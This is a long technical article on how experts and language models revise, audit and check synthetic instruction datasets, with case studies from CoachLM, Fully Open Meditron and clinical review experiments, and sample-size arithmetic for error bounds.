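The experts revised only about 150 answers mainly to correct errors. Some of the expanded answers may also have contained corrections, since each answer was counted only once. Even so, the standard steered the experts towards expansion, and translators are unlikely to notice a wrong drug dose or an overturned precedent. The experts also revised 1,079 of the instructions, and about two thirds of those revisions changed only language and layout.

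### A model that learns from the revisions

The work took 129 person-days, including preliminary sorting and quality control. Each person examined about 47 pairs per day. At this rate, all 52,000 Alpaca pairs would take 1,118 person-days, or roughly five years for one person. Generating those 52,000 pairs had cost less than $500.

Liu and colleagues therefore trained a model to imitate the experts. They turned each expert revision into a training example that asked the model to improve the original instruction-response pair and gave the expert's version as the answer. They used LoRA to fine-tune ChatGLM2, a Chinese model with 6 billion parameters, on these examples. The resulting model, CoachLM, rewrote nearly all of Alpaca, and the team trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on the revised dataset.

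CoachLM worked best when it was trained on only about 700 of the revisions, the 30% that the experts had edited most heavily. The team measured editing by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. They think training on barely changed pairs makes the reviser copy its input, which is plausible, but the measure also gives more weight to additions than to corrections. Changing "three days" to "five days" counts as 4, although it may matter a great deal to a patient, while adding "I hope you feel better soon." counts as almost 30. Selecting the heaviest edits therefore probably also selected the answers that the experts had expanded most. CoachLM learned to expand answers too, and the average answer in Alpaca grew from 44 words to 143.

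A separate model judged the student models by comparing their answers with reference answers on four sets of questions. The first column below shows results on the team's own test, for which other language experts wrote or edited the reference answers. A tie counts as half a win.

| Student's training data | CoachLM's own test | PandaLM test | Vicuna test | Self-Instruct test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
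| Original Alpaca | 48.0% | 62.6% | 38.8% | 53.8% |
| Alpaca with the expert revisions merged in | 52.0% | 65.3% | 42.5% | 55.0% |
| Alpaca revised throughout by CoachLM | 67.7% | 83.5% | 46.9% | 76.0% |

The expert revisions raised the score on the team's own test by 4.0 points, which is respectable given that they replaced only 4% of the dataset. The gain grew steadily as the team added more revisions, including the lightly edited ones. Liu and colleagues estimate that about 7,300 expert-revised pairs would have matched CoachLM's result, but this assumes the gain would keep growing linearly up to three times the number of revisions they had.

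How much the dataset appears to improve depends heavily on who rated it. When ChatGPT rated the answers from 0 to 5, the share above 4.5 rose from 17.7% to 78.9%. Three language experts who did not know which version they were reading raised their average score only from 71.2 to 75.0 out of 100. Much of the difference comes from the 4.5 cut-off. ChatGPT's average rating rose only from 3.95 to 4.31, and if most answers gain about half a point, many can cross the cut-off at once. The experts' blind scores for the trained student models also rose moderately, from 58.6 to 64.3.

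### The reviser as a second teacher

Some of the credit for the gain belongs to ChatGLM2, the model CoachLM was built on, and not just to the experts' example. ChatGLM2 had already gone through its own instruction training and reinforcement learning, and it scored 52.7% on the team's test against Alpaca's 48.0%. CoachLM rewrote 52,000 answers and tripled their length, so most of the new content must have come from the model itself.

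An experiment by Liu and colleagues helps separate the two influences. They trained three different models on the same 2,301 expert revisions, used each one to revise the Alpaca dataset, and trained a student model on each revised version.

| Model behind the reviser | Student's win rate |
|---|---|
| No revision | 48.0% |
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 49.3% |
| ChatGLM, 6 billion parameters | 54.0% |
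| ChatGLM2, 6 billion parameters | 56.7% |

LLaMA was also the student's starting model, so when it revised the pairs, no stronger model was involved. The gain shrank to just 1.3 points, or about two questions on the 150-question test. This is good evidence that the stronger reviser acted as a second teacher, although LLaMA had no earlier instruction training and may have been bad at revising.

ChatGLM2 also produced better training data after learning from the experts' examples than when it revised Alpaca without that training. The best student scored 67.7%, well above ChatGLM2 itself, so it did more than inherit the reviser's general ability. Most likely, the experts showed ChatGLM2 what kind of answer to write and ChatGLM2 supplied the content. Having ChatGLM2 answer all 52,000 instructions from scratch would be an obvious further test, but Liu and colleagues did not report doing this.

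A second teacher also makes its own mistakes. One evaluator described a case where CoachLM left an invented claim uncorrected and added detail to it as if it were true. A reviser trained mostly on examples of experts expanding answers is prone to this, and each added detail makes the false claim more convincing. Another evaluator complained that CoachLM explained simple sums at excessive length.

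Huawei then used CoachLM on about 40,000 pairs from real users, as a first pass before human annotators. The annotators' output rose from around 80 finished pairs per person-day to nearly 100. Liu and colleagues credit CoachLM with a gain of 15 to 20%, after allowing for the annotators' growing practice. The batch would have taken 500 person-days at the old rate, so CoachLM saved roughly 65 to 85 person-days and took under ten hours on one graphics processor. The estimated gain comes from comparing two successive batches, which may have differed in difficulty, but even a smaller saving would have justified the computing time.

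More recent revisers can learn without any expert examples. In *North Small Translate*, Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026) describe how they made training examples for a translation model at the Canadian company Cohere. One model drafted a translation and a stronger model corrected it. A model judge scored both versions, and the team kept the example only if the correction had raised the score. This is a better criterion than the amount of editing, since it can keep a short correction of a serious error and reject a long, useless one. However, it depends on the judge recognising the error, and a judge that can recognise a mistake about a drug interaction is much harder to get than one that can recognise a mistranslated sentence.

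### Time per answer when experts know the field

Language experts are cheaper than doctors, so the figures from Alpaca are of little use for estimating the cost of revision in medicine. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) measured that cost at an Indian eye hospital. Nine eye surgeons answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery in three ways: by writing from scratch, by editing a draft from GPT-4o, and by telling the model what to change. Other surgeons in the study then rated the answers without knowing how their colleagues had produced them.

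| Method | Average time per answer | Share of drafts changed | Average time when the surgeon changed the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing from scratch | 52.0 seconds | – | – |
| Editing a draft | 27.9 seconds | 23.6% | 50.2 seconds |
| Giving instructions for changes | 46.4 seconds | 35.4% | 85.3 seconds |

Reviewing drafts halved the average time per answer only because the surgeons accepted most drafts unchanged. Editing a draft took as long as writing a new answer. These figures imply that the surgeons spent about 21 seconds on each draft they accepted, which is little time to read and check some 350 characters of medical advice. Surgeons reading this quickly may miss errors, which limits how far a builder can trust the time saving.

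The comparison somewhat understates the value of editing, because the surgeons' own answers averaged only 90 characters. One surgeon answered a question about blood pressure medicine on the day of surgery with "Follow your doctor's instructions carefully", which colleagues rated as incomplete. The edited drafts received higher ratings for accuracy, completeness and safety. If a dataset needs full answers, writing them from scratch would take the surgeons considerably longer than 52 seconds.

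The surgeons' changes were very different from those the language experts made to Alpaca. The surgeons made 63 deletions, 43 additions and 27 corrections, and reworded 9 passages. When they edited drafts directly, they shortened them by about a quarter. Several corrections needed a specialist. GPT-4o had wrongly told patients that surgeons do not put a needle in the eye during cataract surgery, and had recommended six hours of fasting where two are enough under local anaesthetic. Without a rule that rewards richness, these experts preferred brevity. The revision standard can therefore decide whether a student model learns to write long or short answers.

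Experts can also just comment on the draft and let a model rewrite it. Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal of Microsoft tried this in *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026), with 411 finance professionals and 520 questions about listed companies. For each question, the professionals compared three model-written answers, chose the best and wrote what they liked and what they would change. A model then revised the answers using a summary of these comments.

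Each critique took less than five minutes, whereas writing such an answer from scratch would take an estimated two to four hours. Each question received about seven critiques, however, so the difference per question is smaller. At two to three minutes per critique, each question took 15 to 22 minutes of professional time and cost about $11 in fees. Many of the critiques gave little usable feedback, and nearly a third of the suggestions for improvement were blank or at most five words long.

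In a blind test on 50 questions, 100 other professionals rated the original best answers 6.87 out of 10 on average and the revised ones 7.33. Answers revised by a model given only the winner of the vote, without any comments, scored almost the same, at 7.29. No model revised the answers without expert input, so the test cannot show how much of the improvement came from the professionals.

Revision helped the weakest answers most, by up to four points, while originals rated 9 or 10 lost an average of 2.2. Part of this pattern is statistical, because only about ten people rated each answer and an original that happened to get generous raters will seem to get worse with any change. But Ling and colleagues also found that the model had restructured good answers unnecessarily and made them less specific. A builder should probably revise only drafts that fall below a set standard. Ling and colleagues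 recommend the method for judging usefulness and clear writing, but advise against it where exact facts or figures matter unless someone verifies them. They built the dataset for evaluating models and did not train a student model on it.

### Edits that contain more than the question

Hospitals that already use a model to draft notes collect expert revisions every day, but training on these revisions can teach a student model to invent details. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) analysed notes from 30,000 patient encounters, which a commercial tool had drafted and clinicians had reviewed. It estimated that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one addition that the model's input did not support. The clinician might have remembered a conversation or seen a new test result. The addition is correct, but the student cannot derive it from the input, so it learns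 to make up something similar.

Real edits of this kind are not public, so the team simulated them. Three small models drafted summaries of 5,821 hospital stays, and GPT-5.5 edited each draft to match the content and style of the summary a clinician had written. The team then trained each small model on the edited versions of its own drafts. In the table, overlap measures how closely the medical terms match those in the clinician's summary, and accuracy is a score from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the patient's notes.

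| Student | Overlap, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 0.229 → 0.359 | 2.32 → 2.14 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 0.253 → 0.380 | 3.39 → 1.94 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.290 → 0.363 | 2.92 → 1.95 |

All three students learned to write more like clinicians, but they also invented more information. To prevent these inventions, Jeong and colleagues had GPT-5.5 split every revision into single changes, look for each in the patient's notes and undo the clinical changes that had no support there. Students trained on the remaining edits kept much of the gain in overlap and stayed about as faithful to the notes as their starting models. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten patients and judged the starting model's better grounded in eight cases than those of the student trained on unfiltered edits. When the student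 was trained on filtered edits, its summaries were at least as well grounded as the starting model's in nine cases. For one of the models, the filter agreed with clinicians on only about 78% of the changes they checked.

The same problem can arise in question-and-answer pairs, but not with every added fact. The student model should learn general facts that a doctor adds, such as the usual length of a treatment. But a fact about the particular patient, such as an allergy that the question never mentions, should be added to the question or left out. The standard that revisers follow should include this distinction explicitly.

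### Having a stronger model rewrite human answers

Some builders start from answers people have already written, for example on a professional forum. These may be correct but terse, badly organised or inconsistent in style, and a stronger model can rewrite them. *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (2024) suggests that rewriting might help even if the content stays the same, because models learn better from familiar text, and text by language models is more familiar to them than text by people. The paper also warns that a weak rewriter may spoil a correct answer, and reports that even GPT-4 often failed when asked to correct a wrong answer with as few changes as possible.

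An early medical test by Guo, Wang and colleagues (2023), *Improving Small Language Models on PubMedQA via Generative Data Augmentation*, gave confusing results. The researchers started from 450 existing pairs about biomedical research, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 either rewrite them or write new ones, and tested two student models on 500 questions.

| Training data | LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | BioGPT, 1.6 billion parameters |
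|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 59.4% | 63.0% |
| With rewrites by GPT-3.5 | 64.2% | 72.0% |
| With new pairs by GPT-3.5 | 55.2% | 71.8% |
| With rewrites by GPT-4 | 54.0% | 65.4% |
| With new pairs by GPT-4 | 57.6% | 75.4% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 lacked the medical knowledge to write useful new pairs, while GPT-4 had enough. Their figures only partly support this. New pairs by GPT-3.5 made LLaMA worse but raised BioGPT's score by 8.8 points, and GPT-4's rewrites also made LLaMA worse. The table gives the best of several training settings in each case, so small differences mean little. GPT-3.5 answered only 37.2% of the test questions correctly, yet its rewrites improved both LLaMA and BioGPT. A model can therefore improve a pair without being able to answer the question itself, as long as the pair includes the answer.

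In *SCAR*, Li, Hua and colleagues (2024) made a cleaner comparison by keeping the questions fixed and training students on three kinds of answer: the human original, a model's rewrite of it, and an answer the same model wrote without seeing the original. One student was trained on 944 coding questions and another on 407 general ones. The win rates are so low because they are measured against a version of GPT-4.

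| Answers in the training data | Coding problems solved at the first attempt | Win rate on general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Human originals | 26.6% | 1.9% |
| Rewrites by GPT-3.5 | 29.8% | 3.6% |
| Fresh answers by GPT-3.5 | 31.0% | 5.7% |
| Rewrites by Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 26.6% | 3.8% |
| Fresh answers by Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 26.4% | 6.2% |

With a capable model, rewritten answers did better than the human originals, and fresh answers did better still. Li and colleagues attribute this to the model's predictable content and uniform style, whereas human answers vary in both. With the weaker Llama model, a sample of fresh coding answers scored only 1.70 on average for correctness, against 2.68 for its rewrites and 3.70 for the human originals. Even the rewrites gave the student no real advantage over the human code. On general questions, Llama's fresh answers still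 did best, perhaps because the model judge could not check them by running a program and could reward a confident style.

*Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports the opposite result. The researchers took web pages as answers and had a model write an instruction to suit each one. The 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 then either rewrote the page as an answer or answered the instruction without seeing the page. With 25,600 pairs of each kind, the student trained on rewrites won 90.2% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, against 87.6% for the student trained on fresh answers. In a larger run, rewriting all the pages also did better than keeping only the good ones unrewritten (90.5% against 87.4%), and rewriting only the good ones did best, at 91.7%. Smaller rewriters produced worse answers.

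The two findings are consistent if the value of the human text depends on what the model already knows. GPT-3.5 could answer most of Li's general questions unaided, so the originals added little. In Nguyen's experiment, the instructions were written to fit web pages, which may contain facts that a Llama model cannot recall. Specialised datasets are more like these web pages than Li's questions. An experienced lawyer's answer is valuable because it contains things the stronger model would not have said, and a builder who replaces it with a fresh answer loses them.

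Becker and colleagues deliberately use rewriting to remove facts. They ask the starting model five questions about each claim in a human answer, collect two replies to each question, and have a model delete the claim, even if it is true, when the replies show that the starting model lacks that knowledge. In one case, the starting model attributed the words of the Beatles song "Dear Prudence" to U2 in all ten replies, so the rewriter replaced the correct answer with a refusal. This is a reasonable way to discourage a general assistant from inventing facts, but in a specialised dataset it would delete much of what the student is supposed to learn.

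The choice of model for the rewriting also matters. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) compared teacher-written and student-written versions of the same content in an experiment on instilling attitudes such as concern for animal welfare. Training on the student's own versions preserved more of its ability to answer hard science questions, but training on the teacher's versions instilled the attitude more strongly. The experiment did not concern medical or legal knowledge, but a builder whose student loses general ability could try having the student rephrase the revised answers before training on them.

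### What to ask of a reviser

Even with a capable model as the reviser, the wording of the prompt can affect how many claims it softens. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, had language models revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that people wrote before ChatGPT existed. When the prompt asked only for polishing, the models softened between 3% and 11% of the claims. When it asked for a paragraph that would withstand peer review, they softened between 14% and 33%, and asking for scientific accuracy had much the same effect. GPT-6 Astra softened claims the most and sometimes withdrew them altogether.

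Two doctoral students checked GPT-6 Astra's changes against the full papers. Most of the claims it withdrew had been overstated, but most of the qualifications it added gave a careful reader no new information. A model asked to polish an expert's answer will therefore tend to improve the prose and leave any mistake in place, while a model asked to check the answer will catch some mistakes but add needless caution to the rest. The eye surgeons already found GPT-4o's drafts too hesitant. One said that a patient who asks about swimming after surgery should hear "no, not for the first month".

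Tone can shift in the same way. In *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026), GPT-5 rephrased physicians' answers, and the share with very negative sentiment fell from 40% to 22%. That may comfort patients, but a warning about a dangerous symptom should sound negative. Separating the review of claims from the polishing is safer. A model can first list the claims in an answer that the source does not support, an expert can decide what to do about each, and the model can then polish the wording with instructions not to change any claims.

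## How the data are checked when experts cannot read everything

When a dataset is too large for experts to read in full, its builders have them audit it by reading a small sample to judge the whole, and leave the rest to automatic checks. Fully Open Meditron, EPFL's medical dataset, includes 384,800 pairs written by a teacher model. The eye surgeons who accepted GPT-4o's drafts unchanged spent about 21 seconds on each. At that pace, one physician would need more than 2,200 hours, over a year of full-time work, to read all the Meditron pairs.

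### Four physicians and 384,800 pairs

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues assembled the dataset from four parts, with GPT-OSS-120B as the teacher.

| Part | Pairs | Starting material | Who decided the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight public question sets | 216,719 | Existing questions | Mostly the people who compiled the sets |
| New exam questions | 214,654 | Five example pairs for each new pair | The teacher |
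| Guideline questions | 145,681 | One whole clinical guideline at a time | The teacher, from the guideline |
| New case descriptions | 24,465 | Five cases written by clinicians for each new case | The teacher |

The team prompted the model to write ten multiple-choice questions with answers for each guideline. They had collected 46,469 guidelines from 16 institutions, enough for over 460,000 question-answer pairs at that rate. The dataset contains fewer than a third of that number, and the paper's analysis counts 16,300 source guidelines, so most of the collected guidelines apparently contributed no questions.

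The experience of the four physicians who checked the prompts included emergency medicine, infectious disease, paediatrics and surgery, in Europe, the United States and several African countries. They read the three sample pairs per template independently and then discussed their disagreements. The paper prints prompts for three kinds of pairs, one of them in two versions, so the physicians probably read about a dozen pairs. Besides exempting standard care in poorer settings from the ban on "outdated" treatments, they made three changes to the prompts:

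1. They required each case to include the course of the illness and the patient's location or travels. A fever means something different in Lausanne than after a trip to West Africa.
2. They allowed misleading details in the question, since real patients mention irrelevant things, but required the answer to rest strictly on evidence.
3. They excluded weak sources, such as the online encyclopaedia WikiDoc, and wording that only suited the United States.

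EPFLiGHT, the laboratory behind the project, advertises about 601,000 "clinician-audited examples" on its download page. This overstates the audit, since physicians read only a dozen pairs from the dataset. The paper is more careful, acknowledging that about 64% of the dataset is synthetic and that the audit limits systematic errors but not errors in single items.

### What a sample can show

Suppose a share *p* of the pairs is faulty. A random sample of *n* pairs will contain no faulty pair with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the experts find no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* at which this probability drops to 5%:

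$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

With any higher error rate, more than 95% of such samples would have contained at least one error.

| Pairs read without finding an error | Upper bound on the error rate | Faulty pairs this allows among 384,800 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 243,000 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 22,400 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 3,800 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 380 |

Three sampled pairs can all be good even if the template gets most of its pairs wrong. Checking 300 would be far more informative and, at two minutes each, would take one physician ten hours. The size of the dataset hardly affects the upper bound that this check puts on the error rate, so a builder with a million pairs needs no larger sample than one with 50,000. If the physician finds three errors in the 300, the bound rises to about 2.6%.

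These figures understate the usefulness of reading a template and three of its outputs, because one bad instruction can spoil thousands of pairs in the same way. If it spoils half of a template's pairs, three samples will include at least one spoiled pair 87.5% of the time. Physicians can also spot some faults in the prompt without any sampling, such as a ban on "outdated" treatments. Correcting the guideline prompt can improve up to 145,681 pairs at once. However, if one pair in a hundred contains an isolated error such as a wrong dose, three samples will include such a pair only 3% of the time.

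Some faults are visible only across the whole dataset. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had another model, Qwen3-32B, label the pairs by specialty, severity and patient group. Cardiology appeared in 3.7% of the public questions but in 32.7% of the new exam questions, and lung medicine rose from 2.9% to 32.2%. A physician reading three sensible questions about chest pain could not have known that the teacher model had written tens of thousands like them. The team presents these increases as better coverage of neglected specialties, but they look at least as much like a tendency of the teacher model. The share of questions about adults also rose, from 35.8% to 84.6%, although the team had named children and older people among the groups neglected in the public questions. Some of that rise may come from public questions that gave no age.

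An audit can also mislead if it samples the parts of a dataset unevenly. To train a model that interprets cough, lung and heart sounds, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models as Semantic Teachers*, had GPT-4o write more than 100,000 short clinical reports from the records attached to sound recordings. A pulmonologist read 50 of the reports, ten from each of five collections. None contradicted its record, but six added details that the record did not support. One included the statement "no abnormalities in respiratory function", which normal breath sounds at one spot cannot establish.

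If those 50 reports were a random sample, up to 5.8% of the reports in the dataset could still contradict their records. But one collection supplied about 73,000 of the dataset's reports and at most ten of the 50 sampled. With no contradictions in ten reports, the error rate in that collection could still be as high as 26%. To estimate a single error rate for the whole dataset, a builder should sample each part in proportion to its size or weight each part's results by its size.

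It is also useful to report separate figures for each type of pair. In *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (Sun, Teichman and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 wrote chest X-ray reports and planted errors in them to train a proofreading model. A radiologist and a trainee checked 198 reports for the error GPT-4 was meant to plant. They agreed that the error was present in 95% of the reports meant to confuse left and right, 83% of those meant to contain a transcription error, and only 63% of those meant to reverse a finding, such as "no evidence of emphysema" where there was some. An average over the whole sample would have hidden the fact that more than a third of the reversed findings were unusable.

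### Comparing the teacher's answers with known ones

Exam questions come with a known correct answer, or gold label, so a program can check every response. The Meditron team used a form of rejection sampling, which means drawing several answers from the teacher and keeping only one that passes a check. They had GPT-OSS-120B attempt each question up to eight times, with enough randomness that its answers could differ, and a program compared the final choice in each attempt with the gold label.

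The student learns from the whole answer, including the reasoning, but the program checks only the final choice. An invented question might describe a woman with an uncomplicated urinary infection and an eGFR of 30. The correct option is fosfomycin, because her kidney function is too low for nitrofurantoin. The teacher might choose fosfomycin but wrongly explain that nitrofurantoin does not work against *E. coli*, the usual cause of such infections. The answer would pass, and the student would learn the false reason along with the right drug.

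Eight attempts also give luck a great deal of room. A model that guesses at random among four options, independently each time, will hit the right one at least once with probability

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^{8} \approx 0.90$$

With five options the figure is 83%, and for questions whose answer is yes, no or maybe it is 96%.

GPT-OSS-120B does much better than guessing, so most of its matches on easy questions probably reflect sound knowledge. The doubtful matches are mostly on hard questions. The model correctly answered 68.9% of the test questions from the Indian entrance exams. If it did equally well on the 182,822 training questions from the same source, it got about 57,000 of them wrong at the first attempt. Some of its later matches will have come from better reasoning, but even if it had guessed on all of these questions, about 87% would have passed within the seven remaining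 attempts.

The vote in DS2-Instruct accepts any mistake that the teacher makes every time. Comparing answers with a gold label removes these consistent mistakes, but an unstable guess will eventually match the label and pass. The two checks are easy to combine where gold labels exist. If at least six of eight attempts must match the gold label, random guessing among four options passes only 0.4% of the time. Hard questions also fail this test, so a builder could send them to experts instead of deleting them.

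A gold label is useful for checking the teacher model's answers only if it comes from another source. In Meditron's prompts for new exam questions and guideline questions, the teacher writes both the question and its answer. Comparing the teacher's answers with its own key would therefore measure only its consistency. This applies to 360,335 question-answer pairs, more than half of the dataset.

For such pairs, a second model could answer each question from the guideline without seeing the key, and the builder could set aside every pair where its answer disagrees with the key. The second model should come from a different family than the generator. In *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data*, Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) warn that a critic with the same blind spots as the generator may "certify its own errors". Model judges also have biases,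 and the one Meditron's team used to compare trained student models was much worse than clinicians at telling harmful answers from harmless ones.

Meditron's guideline prompt also instructed the teacher to explain each answer without mentioning the guideline. That makes sense for a student that will answer without the guideline, but a reviewer needs to know where each answer came from. The builder should store the source name and the relevant passage with each pair, outside the training text.

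### Which parts of the dataset helped

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues trained six student models on the full dataset. The medical average below combines four sets of exam-style questions with HealthBench, a set of open-ended medical conversations that a model judge scores against criteria written by physicians. One of the exam-style sets, PubMedQA, consists of yes/no/maybe questions about research abstracts.

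| Student | Medical average, before and after | Gain | Gain without PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 35.6 → 48.4 | 12.8 | 6.5 |
| EuroLLM-9B | 31.9 → 42.7 | 10.7 | 6.5 |
| Apertus-70B | 47.2 → 53.8 | 6.6 | 6.1 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 48.3 → 53.2 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 57.6 → 58.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| EuroLLM-22B | 50.7 → 51.4 | 0.7 | −0.3 |

(For OLMo, the paper prints a starting average of 51.5 and a gain of 1.7, but the five scores it lists average 48.3.)

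The paper concludes that smaller student models benefit most, but much of that difference comes from PubMedQA. Apertus-8B's score on it rose from 37.6%, little better than guessing among three answers, to 75.6%. Part of that rise probably came from learning to answer in the expected form. Without PubMedQA, Apertus-8B gained barely more than the 70-billion-parameter version. Both still improved substantially, whereas EuroLLM-22B showed almost no improvement on these tests.

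The team then removed one part of the dataset at a time and retrained Apertus-70B.

| Training data | Pairs removed | Medical average | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 47.2 | 43.7 |
| Full dataset | 0 | 53.8 | 51.9 |
| Without the public questions | 216,719 | 49.7 | 40.2 |
| Without the new exam questions | 214,654 | 52.7 | 52.0 |
| Without the guideline questions | 145,681 | 54.3 | 52.2 |
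| Without the new case descriptions | 24,465 | 53.7 | 51.4 |

There are almost as many public questions as new exam questions written by the teacher, so the two are easy to compare. Removing the public questions lowered the score by 4.0 points, and removing the teacher's lowered it by 1.1. The public questions have an advantage in the exam-style tests, because three of the four test sets come from the same collections. But the largest drop was on HealthBench, which is unrelated to those collections. This is fairly good evidence that questions written by people, with answers that a program could check, were more useful than the teacher's imitations of them.

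Removing the 145,681 question-and-answer pairs based on real guidelines raised the student's medical average by 0.6 points. The margin of error on each average is about 0.9 points, so the pairs had no measurable effect on these tests. They seem to have mattered a great deal on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam with up to ten options per question. The student scored 32.8% with them and 12.8% without them, which is not far above guessing. Perhaps the guideline pairs, which were all multiple-choice, mainly preserved the student's ability to choose an option.

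Training on the full dataset also made Apertus-70B worse at following precise instructions about the form of an answer. Its score on IFEval, which tests this skill, fell from 64.7% to 41.0%. The score recovered to 61.9% when the team mixed in general instruction pairs amounting to 10% of the data. A physician could have approved every medical pair without predicting this loss, because it came from the lack of general instruction pairs.

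### Correcting or discarding faulty pairs

When a check finds a faulty pair, the builder can repair or discard it. *Increasing Diversity While Maintaining Accuracy* (Chung, Kamar and Amershi, 2023) is an early study of both options. The researchers used GPT-3 to write several thousand short texts for each of eight sorting tasks, such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones, and trained a small classifier on them. To vary the texts, they made GPT-3's word choices more random and discouraged words it had already used often. This also produced more texts that did not fit their labels, such as a negative review labelled positive.

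Replacing every wrong label raised the classifiers' accuracy by 14.4 percentage points. Inspecting only 180 texts and training simple models to extend the corrections to the rest also helped, enough for the classifiers to outperform GPT-3 when it sorted the texts itself from a few examples. Deleting texts that fitted none of the labels had no consistent effect. Chung and colleagues suspect that the deletions also removed useful borderline cases.

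The results favour correction over deletion less clearly than they seem to, because the team corrected texts with the wrong label but deleted texts with no suitable label, and never tried both remedies on the same fault. They also had few texts to delete, under 4% in seven of the eight tasks. To correct the labels, they used a well-trained model in place of a human reviewer. Correcting a medical answer may involve rewriting several sentences and finding a source for them, which is more work than changing a one-word label.

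Editing a draft saved the eye surgeons no time compared with writing an answer. For replies to patients, editing may even take longer, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live trials seldom used the drafts, nearly always had to edit them, and did not consistently save time.

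Generating a new draft costs almost nothing, so a builder should usually discard a faulty answer to a common question and have the teacher model generate another. Correcting the answer makes sense when the question is hard to replace, such as one about a rare drug interaction that an expert supplied as a seed. Discarding every difficult pair would leave a clean dataset that omits the cases where doctors most need help. If the same fault keeps recurring, correcting the prompt is better than discarding or correcting individual answers.

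### How many errors reviewers miss

The 1% bound for 300 clean pairs assumes that the reader notices every error, but physicians often miss errors in drafts by language models. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians received 18 patient messages with model-written replies, which they could edit before sending. Four of the replies contained errors, and on average the physicians failed to correct two thirds of these. At least 13 of the 20 missed the error in each faulty reply, and only one physician addressed all four. Still, 90% of the physicians considered the drafts trustworthy.

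Training in the use of language models does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of model output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. After statistical adjustment, this group's diagnostic accuracy was 14.0 percentage points lower than that of the group whose recommendations did not contain these errors. If the other three cases were unaffected, accuracy on the three with faulty recommendations fell by about 28 points.

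Experience protects reviewers somewhat better. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen these ratings.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
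|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The first ten suggestions were always correct, to establish trust. Dataset reviewers are in a similar position, because a good teacher model will give them long runs of correct answers before a bad one. A builder who saves money by having junior doctors review the data may record far fewer errors only because those doctors miss more of them.

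*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* offers some evidence that experts can use a chatbot's help without simply adopting its output. In a live trial, physicians who had the chatbot's help wrote clinical notes that were practically indistinguishable from those of physicians who did not. But nobody had planted errors for them to find, and because they were seeing patients and reaching their own conclusions, they had much more to compare the output with than someone who approves finished answers at a desk.

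Checking a draft can work very well when there is something to compare it with. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, cites a reduction in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked notes produced by speech recognition. This is probably because a dictated note has a definite original in what the clinician said. The paper adds that omissions are especially hard to spot, because the reader has to notice something that isn't there.

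### Designing a review that finds more errors

The evidence for better review designs is mostly indirect, because the experiments with planted errors varied the quality of the advice, not how physicians checked it. Asking the teacher model to explain its answers does not reliably help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce over-reliance and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people rely on a model more as its output gets harder to verify.

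Making drafts easier to check should therefore help. A reviewer who has to search a 60-page guideline for a treatment length will be tempted to trust the draft, so the builder should put the relevant passage beside each claim. To look for omissions, the expert can first list the points a good answer must contain and then read the draft. In a small audit, experts could also write their own short answer before reading the draft. The eye surgeons needed about 52 seconds per answer, so 300 pairs would take a little over four extra hours. No experiment described here tests these measures on dataset reviewers.

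A builder can at least measure how well the reviewers are doing, by mixing pairs with known errors into the sample. If reviewers notice a share *s* of the planted errors and are equally good at finding real ones, the upper bound after a clean sample becomes

$$p_{\max} = \frac{1 - 0.05^{1/n}}{s}$$

If reviewers find no errors in 300 pairs, the upper bound on the error rate is 1% only if they catch every error. If they catch one in three, like Biro's physicians, the bound rises to 3%, and they would have to read about 900 pairs without finding an error to bring it back to 1%. Errors planted to measure how many the reviewers catch should resemble the teacher's real mistakes, and an expert has to confirm that each one is there. Many of the reversed findings that GPT-4 was supposed to plant for Sun and colleagues would have been useless for this test. The builder must also remove the planted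 pairs before training.

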